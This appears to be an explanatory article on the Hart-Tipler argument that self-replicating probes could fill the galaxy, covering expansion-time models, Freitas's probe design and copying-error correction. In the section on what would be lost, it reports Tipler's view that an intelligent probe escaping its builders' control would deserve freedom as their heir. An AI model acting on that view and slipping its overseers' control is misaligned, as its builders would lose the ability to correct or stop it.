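# Could One Self-Replicating Intelligence Overrun the Galaxy?

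## What is the claim that one replicating intelligence could overrun the galaxy?

The claim is that one intelligent machine, able to copy itself from whatever material it finds, could spread from star to star until its copies had reached every star in the Milky Way. Early estimates of how long this would take range from under a million years to about 300 million, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. A single successful launch would be enough, and the builders could die out long before the copies had finished.

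The usual name for such a machine is a self-replicating probe, or a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. A probe that is itself intelligent, or the population descended from one, is a replicating mind. An expansionist is any civilization or machine that keeps spreading and takes over the places it reaches. The claim rests on five premises:

1. Someone can build a machine that makes working copies of itself out of the rock, ice and gas around another star.
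2. The machine can cross the space between stars and arrive in working order.
3. The copies do what the original did: they make more copies and send them on.
4. At least one builder launches such a machine and lets it run.
5. The time the copies need to reach every star is short beside the age of the galaxy.

Nothing in the list requires hostility, or a speed anywhere near that of light.

### Distances, speeds and ages

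Light travels about 300,000 kilometers a second, so in a year it covers roughly 9.5 trillion kilometers, a distance called a light-year. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away. The Milky Way is a disc some 100,000 light-years across, with between 100 billion and 400 billion stars.

Astronomers usually give starship speeds as fractions of the speed of light, written c. At 0.1c, a journey of ten light-years takes a century. The Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, move at about 0.00006c, and at that speed a trip to the nearest star would take about 70,000 years.

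The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and the oldest stars in the galaxy are not much younger. Earth formed only 4.5 billion years ago, so any civilization on a planet of an older star could have had a head start of billions of years. If ten billion years of galactic history were a single calendar year, a million years would last less than an hour, and 300 million about eleven days.

### From von Neumann to Hart

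Von Neumann seems never to have written about starships. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he applied his idea to interstellar travel, and they prefer not to name the probes after him. In the late 1940s, he worked out the logic of a machine that reproduces. His design has a written description of the machine, a constructor that can build whatever a description specifies, and a copier that duplicates descriptions. The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor and copier. Then the copier duplicates the description and passes the duplicate to the new machine. This way the description never has to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine was a pattern on an abstract grid of cells, so it showed that machine self-reproduction is logically possible,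 but not how to build a physical machine that does it.

The idea of the probe came from the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell. In a 1960 paper, according to the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams, he proposed that a civilization might send out probes instead of radio signals. A probe would wait in a planetary system, listen for transmissions and repeat them back to announce itself. The drawback was that someone had to pay for a probe to every star.

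The computer scientist Michael Arbib joined the two ideas in 1974. He imagined machines that reproduce each time they have traveled a set distance, so that a sphere of them expands from the home planet without the machines becoming more spread out. He also wondered what would happen if they started to mutate. *Chapter 6 More Recent Developments*, part of a history of self-reproducing machines, credits the physicist J. D. Bernal with the idea of a self-reproducing spacecraft forty-five years before Arbib.

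Unlike these writers, the astrophysicist Michael Hart drew a conclusion about whether aliens exist. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) starts from the observation that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. Hart called this Fact A and thought scientists had overlooked it because it was so plain. Colleagues of the physicist Enrico Fermi remembered him asking where everybody was over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, and the puzzle has been named after him since the 1970s.

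Hart sorted the alternatives to his own explanation of Fact A into four groups. The first is that interstellar travel is physically infeasible. Hart answered that a ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and stop again, on nuclear fuel weighing about nine times as much as the ship. The second is that aliens did not choose to come, perhaps because they prefer contemplation, blew themselves up, or keep Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart replied that such an explanation might account for the inhabitants of one planet in 600,000 BC, but it must also hold for their descendants a thousand years later and for every other species in the galaxy at every date. The third is that they set out too recently to have arrived. On his figures, that would mean the galaxy took about 10 billion years to produce its first spacefaring species and then produced a second, ourselves, within two million years.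 The fourth is that they came long ago and left, which would not explain why nobody else came and stayed.

He concluded that we are very probably alone in the galaxy. This conclusion depends mostly on the reply to the explanations that civilizations stay at home. That reply is strong if civilizations are numerous and independent of one another, but weak if there have only ever been three or four.

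### What changed when machines replaced colonists

Hart imagined living colonists who might hibernate, live for thousands of years, or raise several generations on the way. He mentioned robots carrying frozen embryos only in passing, among the highly speculative options. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (1981) proposed sending machines instead in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan version of a paper he had published in English the year before. He assumed that any species able to communicate between stars would have rockets at least as good as ours and would build a self-replicating constructor of human-level intelligence within about a century. He thought humanity could not start colonizing the galaxy immediately because its computers, not its rockets, were inadequate.

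This made expansion cheap. A colony ship has to carry people and everything that keeps them alive, while Tipler's probe carries one device that can make all the others from the asteroids and comets it finds on arrival. The builders pay only for the first few launches. Tipler thought three would be enough and would cost about three billion dollars in total, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program. The probes would not become obsolete on the way, because the builders could radio them the plans for newer equipment.

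A machine that repairs itself could also make trips too long for a living crew. Tipler estimated that a probe using a chemical rocket and swinging past Jupiter and the Sun would travel at about 0.0003c, taking more than ten thousand years to reach the nearest stars. If the builders wanted living descendants there, the probe could synthesize fertilized eggs on arrival and raise the children.

The probe argument most weakens the old explanation that civilizations destroy themselves. Once launched, the probes keep spreading even if the civilization that built them dies, so a nuclear war explains Fact A only if it comes before the launch. Tipler calculated that if every civilization perished or lost interest within a century of taking up interstellar communication, the galaxy would hold about ten of them at any one time, even on Carl Sagan's optimistic figures for how often civilizations arise.

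Tipler did not originate the machine, as Freitas and Merkle point out. Robert Freitas had already made an engineering study of one in 1979 and 1980. He took Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship, and added what it would need to copy itself using material from the atmosphere and moons of a planet like Jupiter. His probe carried a 443-ton seed that would grow into a large factory and then build complete probes, each with its own seed. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas argues that a machine can depend on its surroundings in this way and still count as reproducing itself, since people also need a well-stocked environment of air, water and food.

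What Tipler added was the inference, and he put it in numbers. The Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how many civilizations exist, multiplies a string of probabilities. In Tipler's form it gives the chance p that a star system produces a species that attempts interstellar communication within about five billion years:

p = f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c

Here f_p is the chance that the star has planets, n_e the number of habitable ones, f_l the chance that life starts on such a planet, f_i the chance that it becomes intelligent, and f_c the chance that the intelligent species tries to communicate. Tipler took N, the number of systems old enough for all this to have happened, to be about 10^11. If any of them had produced such a species, its probes would be here. They are not, so p is at most about 1/N, and the product of the biological and social factors, f_l f_i f_c, is at most about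 10^-10. We should therefore expect at most one civilization in the galaxy, which is ours.

The absence of probes implies an absence of civilizations only if nearly every communicating species sends probes. Without that assumption, it limits how many species could have launched probes, but not how many exist.

### The quarrel in *Physics Today*

Tipler (1981) published a short version of the argument, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, in *Physics Today* in April 1981, and the magazine printed replies in March 1982. Preuss and Bolin, physicists from other specialties, were delighted with it in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, having wondered why so few people challenged Sagan's confidence in countless civilizations. Ornstein (1982), a biologist, saw self-replicating machines in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* as a way around the cost and fragility of human-like colonists.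 He also doubted that anyone was out there, but on evolutionary grounds.

Most of the others objected. Frank Drake, author of the equation, complained in his letter of a readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable." He calculated that a probe would have to travel at 0.1c to report back within about a century, and that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. He asked who would pay for that when they could turn their polar regions into gardens instead. Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, replied that his probe needed only 0.0001c. He said it would brake in the outskirts of the target system, mine asteroids there, and cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars.

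That solves the energy problem Drake raised, but only by making the wait enormous, which was the other half of the objection. Michael Gerver, a plasma physicist, observed that our species is reluctant to spend thirty billion dollars on research likely to pay off in ten or twenty years. He could easily believe that the chance of any species spending that much on a result ten thousand years away is below one in ten billion. Both his estimate and Tipler's near-certainty that they would spend it are guesses.

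Jonathan Katz wrote that no device anyone knew how to build in 1981 was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus was. John Daugman thought Tipler's aliens were so like Americans that he was surprised they did not also have to drive Chevys. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford imagined each civilization in turn mistakenly accepting Tipler's proof, switching off its receivers and staying at home.

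The letter writers argued about whether anyone could build the machine and whether anyone would want to, but hardly discussed how long the spread would take. Four decades later, Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, looked back at the parallel debate between Tipler and Sagan, in which Sagan argued for restraint, and found no clear winner. The argument affected politics sooner, if the encyclopedia article *Fermi paradox* is right that Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he moved to end NASA's search for alien signals.

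### A forecast, an inference and a conjecture

People use this reasoning for quite different purposes, and it is possible to accept it for one of them and not for another.

One use of the claim is to forecast what something from Earth could do. The forecast holds only if we can build the machine, it can survive the crossing, its copies continue the process, and someone on Earth lets it run. The speed of the spread matters little, since the galaxy has billions of years ahead of it. Aliens matter only if they could interfere. Hart made such a forecast, expecting cultures descended from ours to occupy most of the galaxy's habitable planets.

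The Hart-Tipler argument proper is the inference that nobody else is out there, and it requires far more. All five premises must hold for civilizations we know nothing about. If civilizations are common, at least one must have released such a machine, not just been able to, and early enough for the copies to have arrived. The argument also needs a further premise, that we would have noticed them. Tipler thought they would have filled the asteroid belt with debris by now, but he conceded that sufficiently advanced visitors could be here and hide.

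The forecast and the inference also affect each other. If nobody has come because nobody else arose, a machine from Earth would find the galaxy empty, but if the reason is that such machines always break down, ours probably would too.

A further conjecture is that this has already happened in some regions, leaving whole galaxies lifeless. That would require that the premises be true and that a builder existed elsewhere. The expansion must also have destroyed living worlds or stopped new ones from arising, which exploration alone would not do. Fact A cannot settle the question because it is evidence about the Milky Way and only weak evidence about other galaxies. If the conjecture is true, intelligence must be rare enough that no such expansion has overrun this galaxy yet, but common enough that one has begun in another.

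### Lost to whom?

The premises don't settle whether an overrun galaxy would be a bad thing, and participants in the early debate gave incompatible answers. Tipler was fairly relaxed about a probe that escaped its builders' control. He thought it would be an intelligent being made of metal instead of flesh and bone, an heir to the civilization that made it and with the same right to freedom. Eric Jones and Barham Smith agreed with him that humanity may well be the galaxy's first technological species, but they found the idea of handing the galaxy to "a swarm of sentient machines" silly when the same technology could carry human genes. In their view, humanity would lose out. Benford worried about beings on other worlds who do not exist yet, because machines that used up the galaxy's industrial materials would condemn later life to a low level of development.

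So what is lost depends on whether the machines are conscious and on what would have lived here if they had never come. It may also depend on who is judging, since a being with no particular attachment to the Milky Way would see it as one galaxy among hundreds of billions.

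## How long would it take to fill the galaxy?

A single ship that called at every star in the Milky Way in turn would have to fly about a trillion light-years. Light itself would need a trillion years for that, some seventy times the age of the universe. Copying gets around the problem by sharing out the journeys, and the sharing goes very fast. The University of Maryland's *Colonization of the Milky Way*, a short teaching text, takes the example of settlers who need 100,000 years to reach the next star and 1,000 more to establish themselves, after which every occupied world sends out another ship. The number of worlds N then doubles roughly every 100,000 years:

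N = 2^(t / 100,000 years)

After ten million years N would be 2^100, or about 10^30. The Milky Way has at most 4 × 10^11 stars.

The doubling breaks down long before then, because the ships run out of new stars within reach. At 30 kilometers a second, or 0.0001c, a ship covers ten light-years in 100,000 years, so after 1.6 million years no ship can be more than 160 light-years from home. By then, doubling would have produced 2^16 settled worlds, or about 65,000. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) reports roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth, and at that density a sphere 160 light-years in radius holds only about 61,000. From then on, most settled worlds have only settled neighbors. Only worlds at the expansion front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled space, still have new stars within reach.

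So after the first million years or two, it hardly matters how many copies each machine makes. A probe that makes a thousand copies fills its own neighborhood sooner than one that makes two, but neither can spread faster than its ships travel. Making many copies also becomes less useful with time because, as Barlow observes, the surface of the explored sphere flattens as it grows, so each colony needs to send out fewer new probes.

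### The speed of the front

The front advances in hops. A probe flies a distance d to a new star at speed v, which takes d/v years. It then spends T years mining, building copies and launching them. The front has gained d light-years in d/v + T years, so its speed u is

u = d / (d/v + T)

With distances in light-years, times in years and v as a fraction of the speed of light, u also comes out as a fraction of the speed of light. Dividing top and bottom by d/v gives a form that is easier to read:

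u = v / (1 + vT/d)

If copying takes much less time than the flight, vT/d is close to zero and the front moves almost as fast as the ships. If it takes much longer, u is close to d/T and hardly depends on the ships' speed. The formula assumes that every hop points straight outward and that every probe arrives and works. Real hops would zigzag, which would slow the front somewhat.

Suppose each hop is five light-years long and each round of copying takes 500 years, Freitas's figure for his probe. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years then takes 20,000 hops. A fast ship, at 0.1c, flies each hop in 50 years. Including copying, each hop takes 550 years and the whole crossing takes 11 million years. The front of the expansion moves at about 0.009c, less than a tenth of the ships' speed.

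A slow ship, at 0.00033c, takes about 15,000 years to fly the same five light-years. Copying adds only 500 years to that, and crossing the galaxy takes about 310 million years.

Here is how each time changes if one input improves and the others stay as they were:

| Change | Fast ship (0.1c) | Slow ship (0.00033c) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 million years | 310 million years |
| Ship twice as fast | 10.5 million | 160 million |
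| Copying twice as fast | 6 million | 305 million |
| Hops ten times as long | 2 million | 301 million |

The fast ship spends 500 of every 550 years stopped, so a better engine would save little time. Even at the speed of light, ships would still need ten million years to fill the galaxy. Quicker copying would save more time, and longer hops would save even more because they mean fewer stops. The slow ship spends nearly all its time in flight, so only a better engine would help.

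Estimates of "hundreds of millions of years" therefore assume slow ships. Ships that fly at 0.1c in hops of five light-years would take 310 million years only if each round of copying lasted more than 15,000 years, about three times as long as people have had writing.

### Hart, Tipler and Jones

Hart's estimate is the shortest of the early ones. He imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, whose colonies would send out expeditions of their own. He calculated that ships flying at 0.1c would traverse "most of our Galaxy" in 650,000 years if nobody paused between trips. T is then zero and the front moves as fast as the ships, so the distance he had in mind must have been 65,000 light-years. If the front passed a star without colonizing it, he expected a colony on a neighboring star to reach it within a few thousand years.

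He also wrote that the time roughly doubles if colonies wait about as long as a voyage lasts before launching new ships. The formula gives the same result. When T equals d/v, the front moves at half the ships' speed, so 650,000 years becomes 1.3 million. For a hop of 20 light-years the wait would be 200 years, which isn't long for colonists to get from landing to building starships.

Tipler's figure was an upper limit. In a passage reprinted on the quotation site Quotewise, he wrote that self-replicating machines and present-day rockets could explore or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years. At his probe's speed of 0.0003c, crossing the full 100,000 light-years would take about 330 million years without stopping, so his limit holds only over a shorter distance. The Sun is about 26,000 light-years from the galaxy's center, so the far edge is some 76,000 light-years away, a flight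 of about 250 million years. If the stops are five light-years apart, the remaining 50 million years would leave roughly 3,000 years for copying at each one. Tipler could have been far off about the copying time without changing the total much.

The physicist Eric Jones assumed the same ships as Hart but got a time almost a hundred times as long. In his chapter of Zuckerman and Hart's collection *Extraterrestrials* (1995), he simulated colonists spreading through a block of space in which possible settlement sites were scattered about seven light-years apart on average. Their ships flew at 0.1c and had a range of about 70 light-years. Each settlement's population grew by 0.1 percent a year, and once it passed a threshold, one person in 10,000 left each year for the nearest sites with room. The edge of the settled region advanced at about 0.0016c, a speed at which it would cross the galaxy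 in 60 million years.

Jones's colonists were slow because they had to breed. The astronomer William Newman found that a simple expression closely matches the results, and it has the same form as the front-speed formula. In place of the copying time T stands the time a new colony needs before it can supply colonists itself:

T = (1/α) × ln(2α/γ)

Here α is the population's yearly growth rate, γ is the fraction that emigrates each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. With Jones's values, T is about 3,000 years, compared with about 70 years of flight. Each step moves the front outward by only about five light-years because the colonists don't travel in straight lines.

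The logarithm makes the result insensitive to how many people emigrate. If only one person in a hundred million left each year, T would rise to about 12,000 years, and Jones put the crossing at no more than 300 million years. He thought that rate was a gross underestimate for humans. At the height of the Irish emigration, one person in a hundred left in a year. Population growth matters more, but the crossing time becomes comparable with the age of the solar system only if populations grow by less than 0.01 percent a year, a tenth of the rate Jones chose. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Estimates of expansion time scales*, the expansion slows or halts only under extreme assumptions about growth, emigration or the range of the ships. Newman and Carl Sagan disagreed. They treated migration as a kind of diffusion and got times of up to 13 billion years for a civilization whose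 population does not grow.

Hart's and Tipler's figures differ by a factor of about 460, nearly all of it because Hart's ships are some 330 times as fast. The small remainder comes from Tipler's longer distance and his stops. Jones and Hart agree about the ships, but their figures differ by a factor of 92 because Jones's front moves about sixty times slower, due to the waiting, and has to travel 1.5 times as far.

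Machines don't have to wait for a population to grow, so they could avoid most of Jones's 3,000-year delay if they copied themselves more quickly. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) expected probes to spread well ahead of any wave of colonists. He added that a civilization of computers might not have a separate wave of colonists. Its population could ride in the probes and settle each system while the next ships were being built. Colonizing the galaxy would then take about as long as exploring it.

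Jones also considered people who live on comets between the stars and don't need planets. They would spread only as fast as the comets drift, about 30 kilometers a second, and he estimated that they would fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Tipler got the same figure, also because he assumed slow travel.

### Fleets that do not copy themselves

If travel at the front determines how fast a civilization spreads, it might manage without self-copying probes by building a large fleet. Cotta and Morales (2009) simulated such a fleet in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*. They divided the part of the galaxy's disc that they considered suitable for life, a ring between about 10,000 and 36,000 light-years from the center, into sectors of 40,000 stars each. A host probe parks in the middle of a sector and releases smaller subprobes, which visit the stars at 0.1c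 and return. The host then carries them to the next sector.

Planning the routes is a version of the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of places. It is extremely hard to solve for tens of thousands of stars. Cotta and Morales sent each subprobe to the nearest unvisited star, then looked for swaps that would shorten its tour. The swaps cut the time by a little over 10 percent.

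Cotta and Morales simulated 50 million years of exploration and projected how long a quarter of the ring would take. Four hosts with four subprobes each would need 11.8 billion years, and eight hosts with eight subprobes each would need 3.1 billion. With 32 of each, it would take 221 million years, and with 64 of each, 68 million. These estimates are optimistic because Cotta and Morales assumed that the fleet would maintain its early rate of progress throughout.

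The number of explored sectors rose linearly because the fleet never grew. A replicating population speeds up, and once its front is wider than the disc is thick, the area it has covered grows with the square of the time. A large enough fleet can still make up the difference. Cotta and Morales estimated that 256 hosts with 256 subprobes each would explore the whole galaxy in 40 to 60 million years, well below Tipler's limit for self-replicating probes. They suggested that a careful civilization might prefer such a fleet, as it would take no longer and carry less risk. But the civilization would have to build more than 65,000 starships itself, and the fleet would explore the galaxy without filling it, since nothing would be left at most of the stars once the last ship wore out.

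Even slow fleets of probes would be likely to reach Earth if enough civilizations sent them. Cotta and Morales calculated how many civilizations could be exploring before the chance that Earth had escaped a visit fell below 5 percent. If probes last 50 million years and leave traces that fade after a million years, the answer is between about 300 and 1,200 civilizations in any million-year period. If the traces last 100 million years, it drops to between 4 and 16.

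### Borrowing speed from the stars

Tipler's probe is slow because its rocket is weak, and a probe might make up for that with gravity. Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, simulated a probe that swings past each star it visits, as the Voyagers swung past planets. Seen from the star, the probe leaves as fast as it came and only its direction changes. But the star is itself moving around the galaxy, and a probe that turns the right way takes some of that motion with it. If the probe approaches at speed w, measured from the star, and turns through an angle δ, its velocity as measured from the galactic center changes by

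Δv = 2w × sin(δ/2)

A gravitational slingshot around a star uses almost no fuel, but the faster a probe flies, the less the star's gravity bends its path. Beyond roughly 1% of the speed of light, the speed gained from an ordinary star is negligible.

Forgan and colleagues started by simulating a single probe in a box of a million stars, travelling at 0.00003c, which they took as roughly the speed of a Voyager. The probe needed 45 billion years to visit every star under its own power, but only 400 million years with slingshots. When it always chose the star that would give it the biggest boost, it took 20 billion years because it kept flying back and forth across the box.

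Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, let the probes replicate. Each probe gathers interstellar gas in flight, builds a copy of itself from the gas and releases the copy at the next star, so copying takes no extra time. In a simulated box of 200,000 stars, replication cut the exploration time from about ten billion years to between five and ten million years for probes using powered flight, and from about 100 million years to one million years for probes using slingshots.

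Reaching the last 1 percent of the stars added about 40 percent to the time for powered flight and nearly tripled it for slingshots. The probes reserved their targets in advance, and every probe knew at once which stars the others had claimed, so a distant probe could claim a star first and keep a nearer probe from going there. This delay comes from a flaw in the probes' instructions, and Nicholson and Forgan proposed giving each star to the nearest probe instead.

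They then roughly extrapolated the trend from 200,000 stars to the galaxy's 100 billion, which gave 100 million years for powered flight and ten million with slingshots. The figure for powered flight cannot be right, because at 0.00003c a probe would take 3.3 billion years to travel 100,000 light-years in a straight line, however many copies it made. The result for the box makes sense, since the box is about 190 light-years wide and a probe at that speed would cross it in about six million years. The extrapolation fails because the galaxy is a thin disc, much wider than a cube with the same number of stars packed in the same way.

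The slingshot figure is possible, but only as a best case, because it requires an average of 0.01c, the speed at which the boosts run out. Probes that never slow down also can't mine or settle anything. They could survey the galaxy in ten million years, but an expansionist that meant to use what it found would have to brake, and would lose its borrowed speed each time. (In summarizing Cotta and Morales, Nicholson and Forgan also give the times for the smallest fleets as 12 and 3 million years, where the original has billions.)

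### Fewer and longer hops

Barlow, a mathematician, planned an exploration based on long hops, with probes flying at 0.01c. The first probes reach between 10 and 100 of the nearest stars after 400 to 2,000 years. Each spends about 1,000 years building a factory, which then sends between 1,000 and 10,000 new probes to stars up to 100 light-years away. Barlow defined this maximum as the greatest distance at which a probe has a better than 90 percent chance of arriving, and assumed it to be 100 light-years.

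A full hop takes 10,000 years of flight and 1,000 of construction, so the front advances 100 light-years every 11,000 years, or about 0.009c. That is the same speed as in the fast-ship example, though Barlow's ships are ten times slower and take twice as long to copy themselves. He rounded the crossing time to ten million years. If the probes were unreliable on long flights and had to stop every five light-years, the crossing would take 30 million years and 20,000 generations of copies instead of 1,000.

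The probes in this scheme are told where to go. Each colony reports by radio to the one that launched it and receives instructions in return. Neighboring colonies agree on who explores what, which would avoid confusion over the last 1 percent. Every hundred years the first colonies ask Earth whether to continue, and if they get no answer for a thousand years, they pass on an order to stop building probes. Radio travels about 110 times faster than the front, so the order could catch up with it. If the front were 50,000 light-years from Earth, it would advance about 450 light-years before the order arrived.

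Barlow also doubted that later expeditions would need to copy themselves at every star. He thought that after about a million systems, the builders would understand planetary systems well enough to care only about the unusual ones. Sending simple scouts that cannot reproduce to the other stars would cut the number of full copies by a factor of about a thousand. The crossing would take just as long, but most stars would end up with a spent scout instead of a working factory.

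### The head start

Estimates for self-replicating machines therefore run from under a million years to a few hundred million, depending mostly on the ships. Recent authors still choose very different parts of that range. The astronomer David Kipping uses a crossing time of 300,000 to 20 million years, according to Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life*. The lower figure is less than half of Hart's and requires the front to move at a third of the speed of light.

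The Hart-Tipler argument depends on how these times compare with the head start that other civilizations could have had. Cotta and Morales cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion. If such a planet took as long as ours to produce a civilization, that civilization could have launched a probe 1.8 billion years ago. A front that takes 11 million years to cross the galaxy could have crossed it more than 160 times since then, and one that takes 310 million years almost six times. However, the estimate covers only the ages of planets, and nobody knows whether evolution typically takes 4.5 billion years to produce a species that builds starships.

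Very slow ships run short of time. At 30 kilometers a second, the speed in the Maryland example, the crossing takes a billion years, which is longer than the low end of the head start. At 0.00003c, the speed of the slingshot probes before any boost, it takes 3.3 billion years, longer than even the high end. But ships as fast as Tipler's would have plenty of time to spare. A probe traveling in hops of five light-years would have to spend 90,000 years on each hop, including the flight, repairs and copying, to use up 1.8 billion years. The copies would also have to still work after 20,000 generations.

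## Could machines copy themselves faithfully for millions of years?

In each of those 20,000 generations, a machine has to build another as good as itself out of rock and gas, with nobody there to make repairs or supply a missing part. If each generation were slightly worse than the last, the spread would stop long before it reached the far side of the galaxy. If some machines came out slightly different but still worked, the ones that arrived might no longer do what their original builders wanted.

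### What a probe has to do on arrival

Freitas's 1980 design shows how much work one round involves. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, the probe brakes into orbit around a small moon of a planet like Jupiter and lands its 443-ton seed. The finished factory uses 13 kinds of robot, nine of which travel in the seed. They work through these steps:

1. Survey satellites look for ore from orbit, and mining robots dig it up.
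2. Refineries separate the ore into elements, and other robots turn these into alloys, plastics and semiconductor crystals.
3. Fabricators make parts, from hull plates to computer chips, and assemblers put them together.
4. Inspection robots sample the output of every stage and check it against the specification.
5. Balloon-borne factories in the giant planet's atmosphere collect helium-3 and deuterium for fusion fuel, and tankers carry it to the moon.
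6. The computers copy the building instructions into six blank memory stores, and the new probe launches with them on board.

For the first 500 years, the seed only makes more of itself. Its mass in tons after t years is

M = 443 × e^(6.66t / 500)

so it doubles about every 52 years and ends up as a factory of 346,000 tons. The factory then spends another 500 years building one probe, which weighs 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fuel. A companion study, *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, assumes that the factory goes on to build another every 500 years. The first copy therefore leaves a thousand years after the landing, twice the copying time in the fast-ship example. If every stop took that long, the fast ship would cross the galaxy in 21 million years instead of 11 million.

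The long growing phase saves time. Freitas calculated that a seed that began building the new probe immediately, with only the tools it had brought, would need 390,000 years. By his formula, growing for somewhat longer than he planned would be faster still. The quickest first copy would take about 720 years, including about 640 of growth.

Refining scarce elements limits how fast a probe can copy itself. Each probe needs 64,000 tons of molybdenum, and Freitas assumed that the moon's rock contains 1.6 parts per million. To collect that much in 500 years, the factory has to process two and a half tons of rock every second. All the other elements together add less than a ton and a half per second. Freitas thought that a probe designed around common elements could weigh a tenth as much or copy itself in a tenth of the time.

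The factory wears out. Freitas gave each balloon-borne plant a working life of about 19 years, so the factory has to build 560 of them to keep 21 running for 500 years.

These are rough estimates. Freitas assumed about a tenfold improvement on the technology of his day and admitted that nobody had done a detailed design study for a starship of this size. He estimated that the first probe would cost about 100 trillion dollars, more than 30,000 times Tipler's estimate for three probes.

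### Motors, circuits and missing parts

The hardest requirement is that the machine must be able to make all its own parts. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a NASA study, imagined landing a 100-ton seed on the Moon that would have only local material to work with. The study asked whether known lunar materials and existing ways to process them could provide every function the factory needed to grow and replicate.

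On the Moon, "almost every function" might be enough, because Earth could send the missing chips. An interstellar probe would have to carry them, and each generation would have to divide what was left among its copies. Enough chips for a million machines would run out after about 20 doublings.

Computers are the parts that self-replicating machines would most likely be unable to make for themselves. Freitas estimated that a ton of robots making electronics would produce less than a thousandth as much, by weight, as a ton of robots making ordinary parts.

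Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Ottawa is working on this problem. Ellery reported in 2022 that the group had 3D-printed electric motors, and that the materials for them could come from asteroids or the Moon. Drills, pumps, robot arms and 3D printers all need motors. He reported less progress on computing, where the group had "identified a means" of printing neural-network circuits, which are webs of simple connected units, from a similar range of materials.

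Ellery also expects 3D printing to combine several of Freitas's robots into one and cut the copying time to a few years at most. He considers mining in an asteroid's very weak gravity one of the chief challenges.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) called self-replication a near-term capability. He argued that the Moon would be an ideal place for a probe to set up its factory, and that the probe could build a simple nuclear reactor from lunar material. He referred readers to the 2022 paper for the feasibility of the probes.

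That paper's claim that such probes are "imminent" is Ellery's own judgment. A printed motor is progress on one component, but a replicator must also refine its raw materials, make working computers and print another printer, all without help. The motor is little help in estimating how long those steps will take.

### How errors build up

Suppose each copy has a chance p of a fault that ruins it. The chance that a line of n generations survives is then

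(1 − p)^n

If the chance of a copying error is one in a thousand per generation, a line of machines has about two chances in a billion of getting through 20,000 generations without one. Lowering the error rate to one in a million raises that chance to 98 percent.

A copy too damaged to reproduce ends only its own line. If every working probe launches two copies, the population keeps growing as long as more than half of the copies work. Small faults are more dangerous, because a slightly damaged probe can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit its faults and add new ones. As Ellery recounts, Kowald argued in 2015 that faults would inevitably accumulate until the probes stopped working, an outcome called an error catastrophe.

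Whether it happens depends on how fast new faults appear and how quickly the damaged probes fall behind. Let Q be the fraction of copies with no new faults, and suppose a flawless probe leaves s times as many working offspring as a flawed one. Flawless probes keep their place in the population only if

s × Q > 1

If flawed probes leave 1 percent fewer offspring, Q has to be above 99 percent. The less harm a fault does, the more accurate the copying has to be to get rid of it.

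Engineers can raise Q by keeping several copies of the instructions and comparing them. Freitas's probe needs about nine trillion bits of instructions, and it carries six complete sets. Three stay near the factory, where the computers read two at a time and check the third if the two differ. Robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon, in case a disaster destroys the factory. Before a launch, the computers compare at least three of the original sets and write the resulting version into the new probe's six sets.

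Suppose one bit in a billion goes bad in each set between one copying and the next. With only one set, each copy would have 9,000 new wrong bits. With three sets and a majority vote, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two sets are wrong in the same place, which has a chance of about 3 × (10^-9)^2. With five sets, at least three must be wrong, and the chance is about 10 × (10^-9)^3.

| Sets compared | New wrong bits per copy | Over 20,000 generations | Among 100 billion probes |
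|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 180 million | 900 trillion |
| 3 | 0.000027 | 0.54 | 2.7 million |
| 5 | 9 × 10^-14 | 1.8 × 10^-9 | 0.009 |

With five sets, there is less than a 1 percent chance of a single wrong bit anywhere in a galaxy of 100 billion probes.

Ellery suggests error-correcting codes, which do the same job with less memory. The Golay code, for example, stores 12 bits of data in a 23-bit block, and a computer can restore the block even if any three bits go bad. That takes less than twice the memory of a single set. At the same error rate, the chance of even one unrecoverable block among 100 billion probes would be less than one in a billion.

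Ellery needs the codes to work for only 24 generations, because he calculates that a population in which every probe makes two copies would outnumber the galaxy's stars by then. His calculation ignores distance, since probes would have to fly more than 4,000 light-years per hop to reach the far side of the galaxy in 24 hops. This mistake doesn't weaken his reply to Kowald, because the codes are good enough for 20,000 generations.

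More seriously, votes and codes correct only faults that occur independently. If the original design contains a mistake, all six sets contain it. If the machine that compares the sets breaks down, it can corrupt them all at once. Tools can also deteriorate while the instructions stay perfect, since a slightly inaccurate lathe will make another inaccurate lathe. Inspection should catch this, as long as the measuring instruments don't drift too. A probe could recalibrate them against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star.

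So an error catastrophe is avoidable, at least for random damage to the instructions. Nobody has tested whether a factory can copy all of itself nearly as accurately as it can copy the instructions in its memory.

### Do the fastest copies win?

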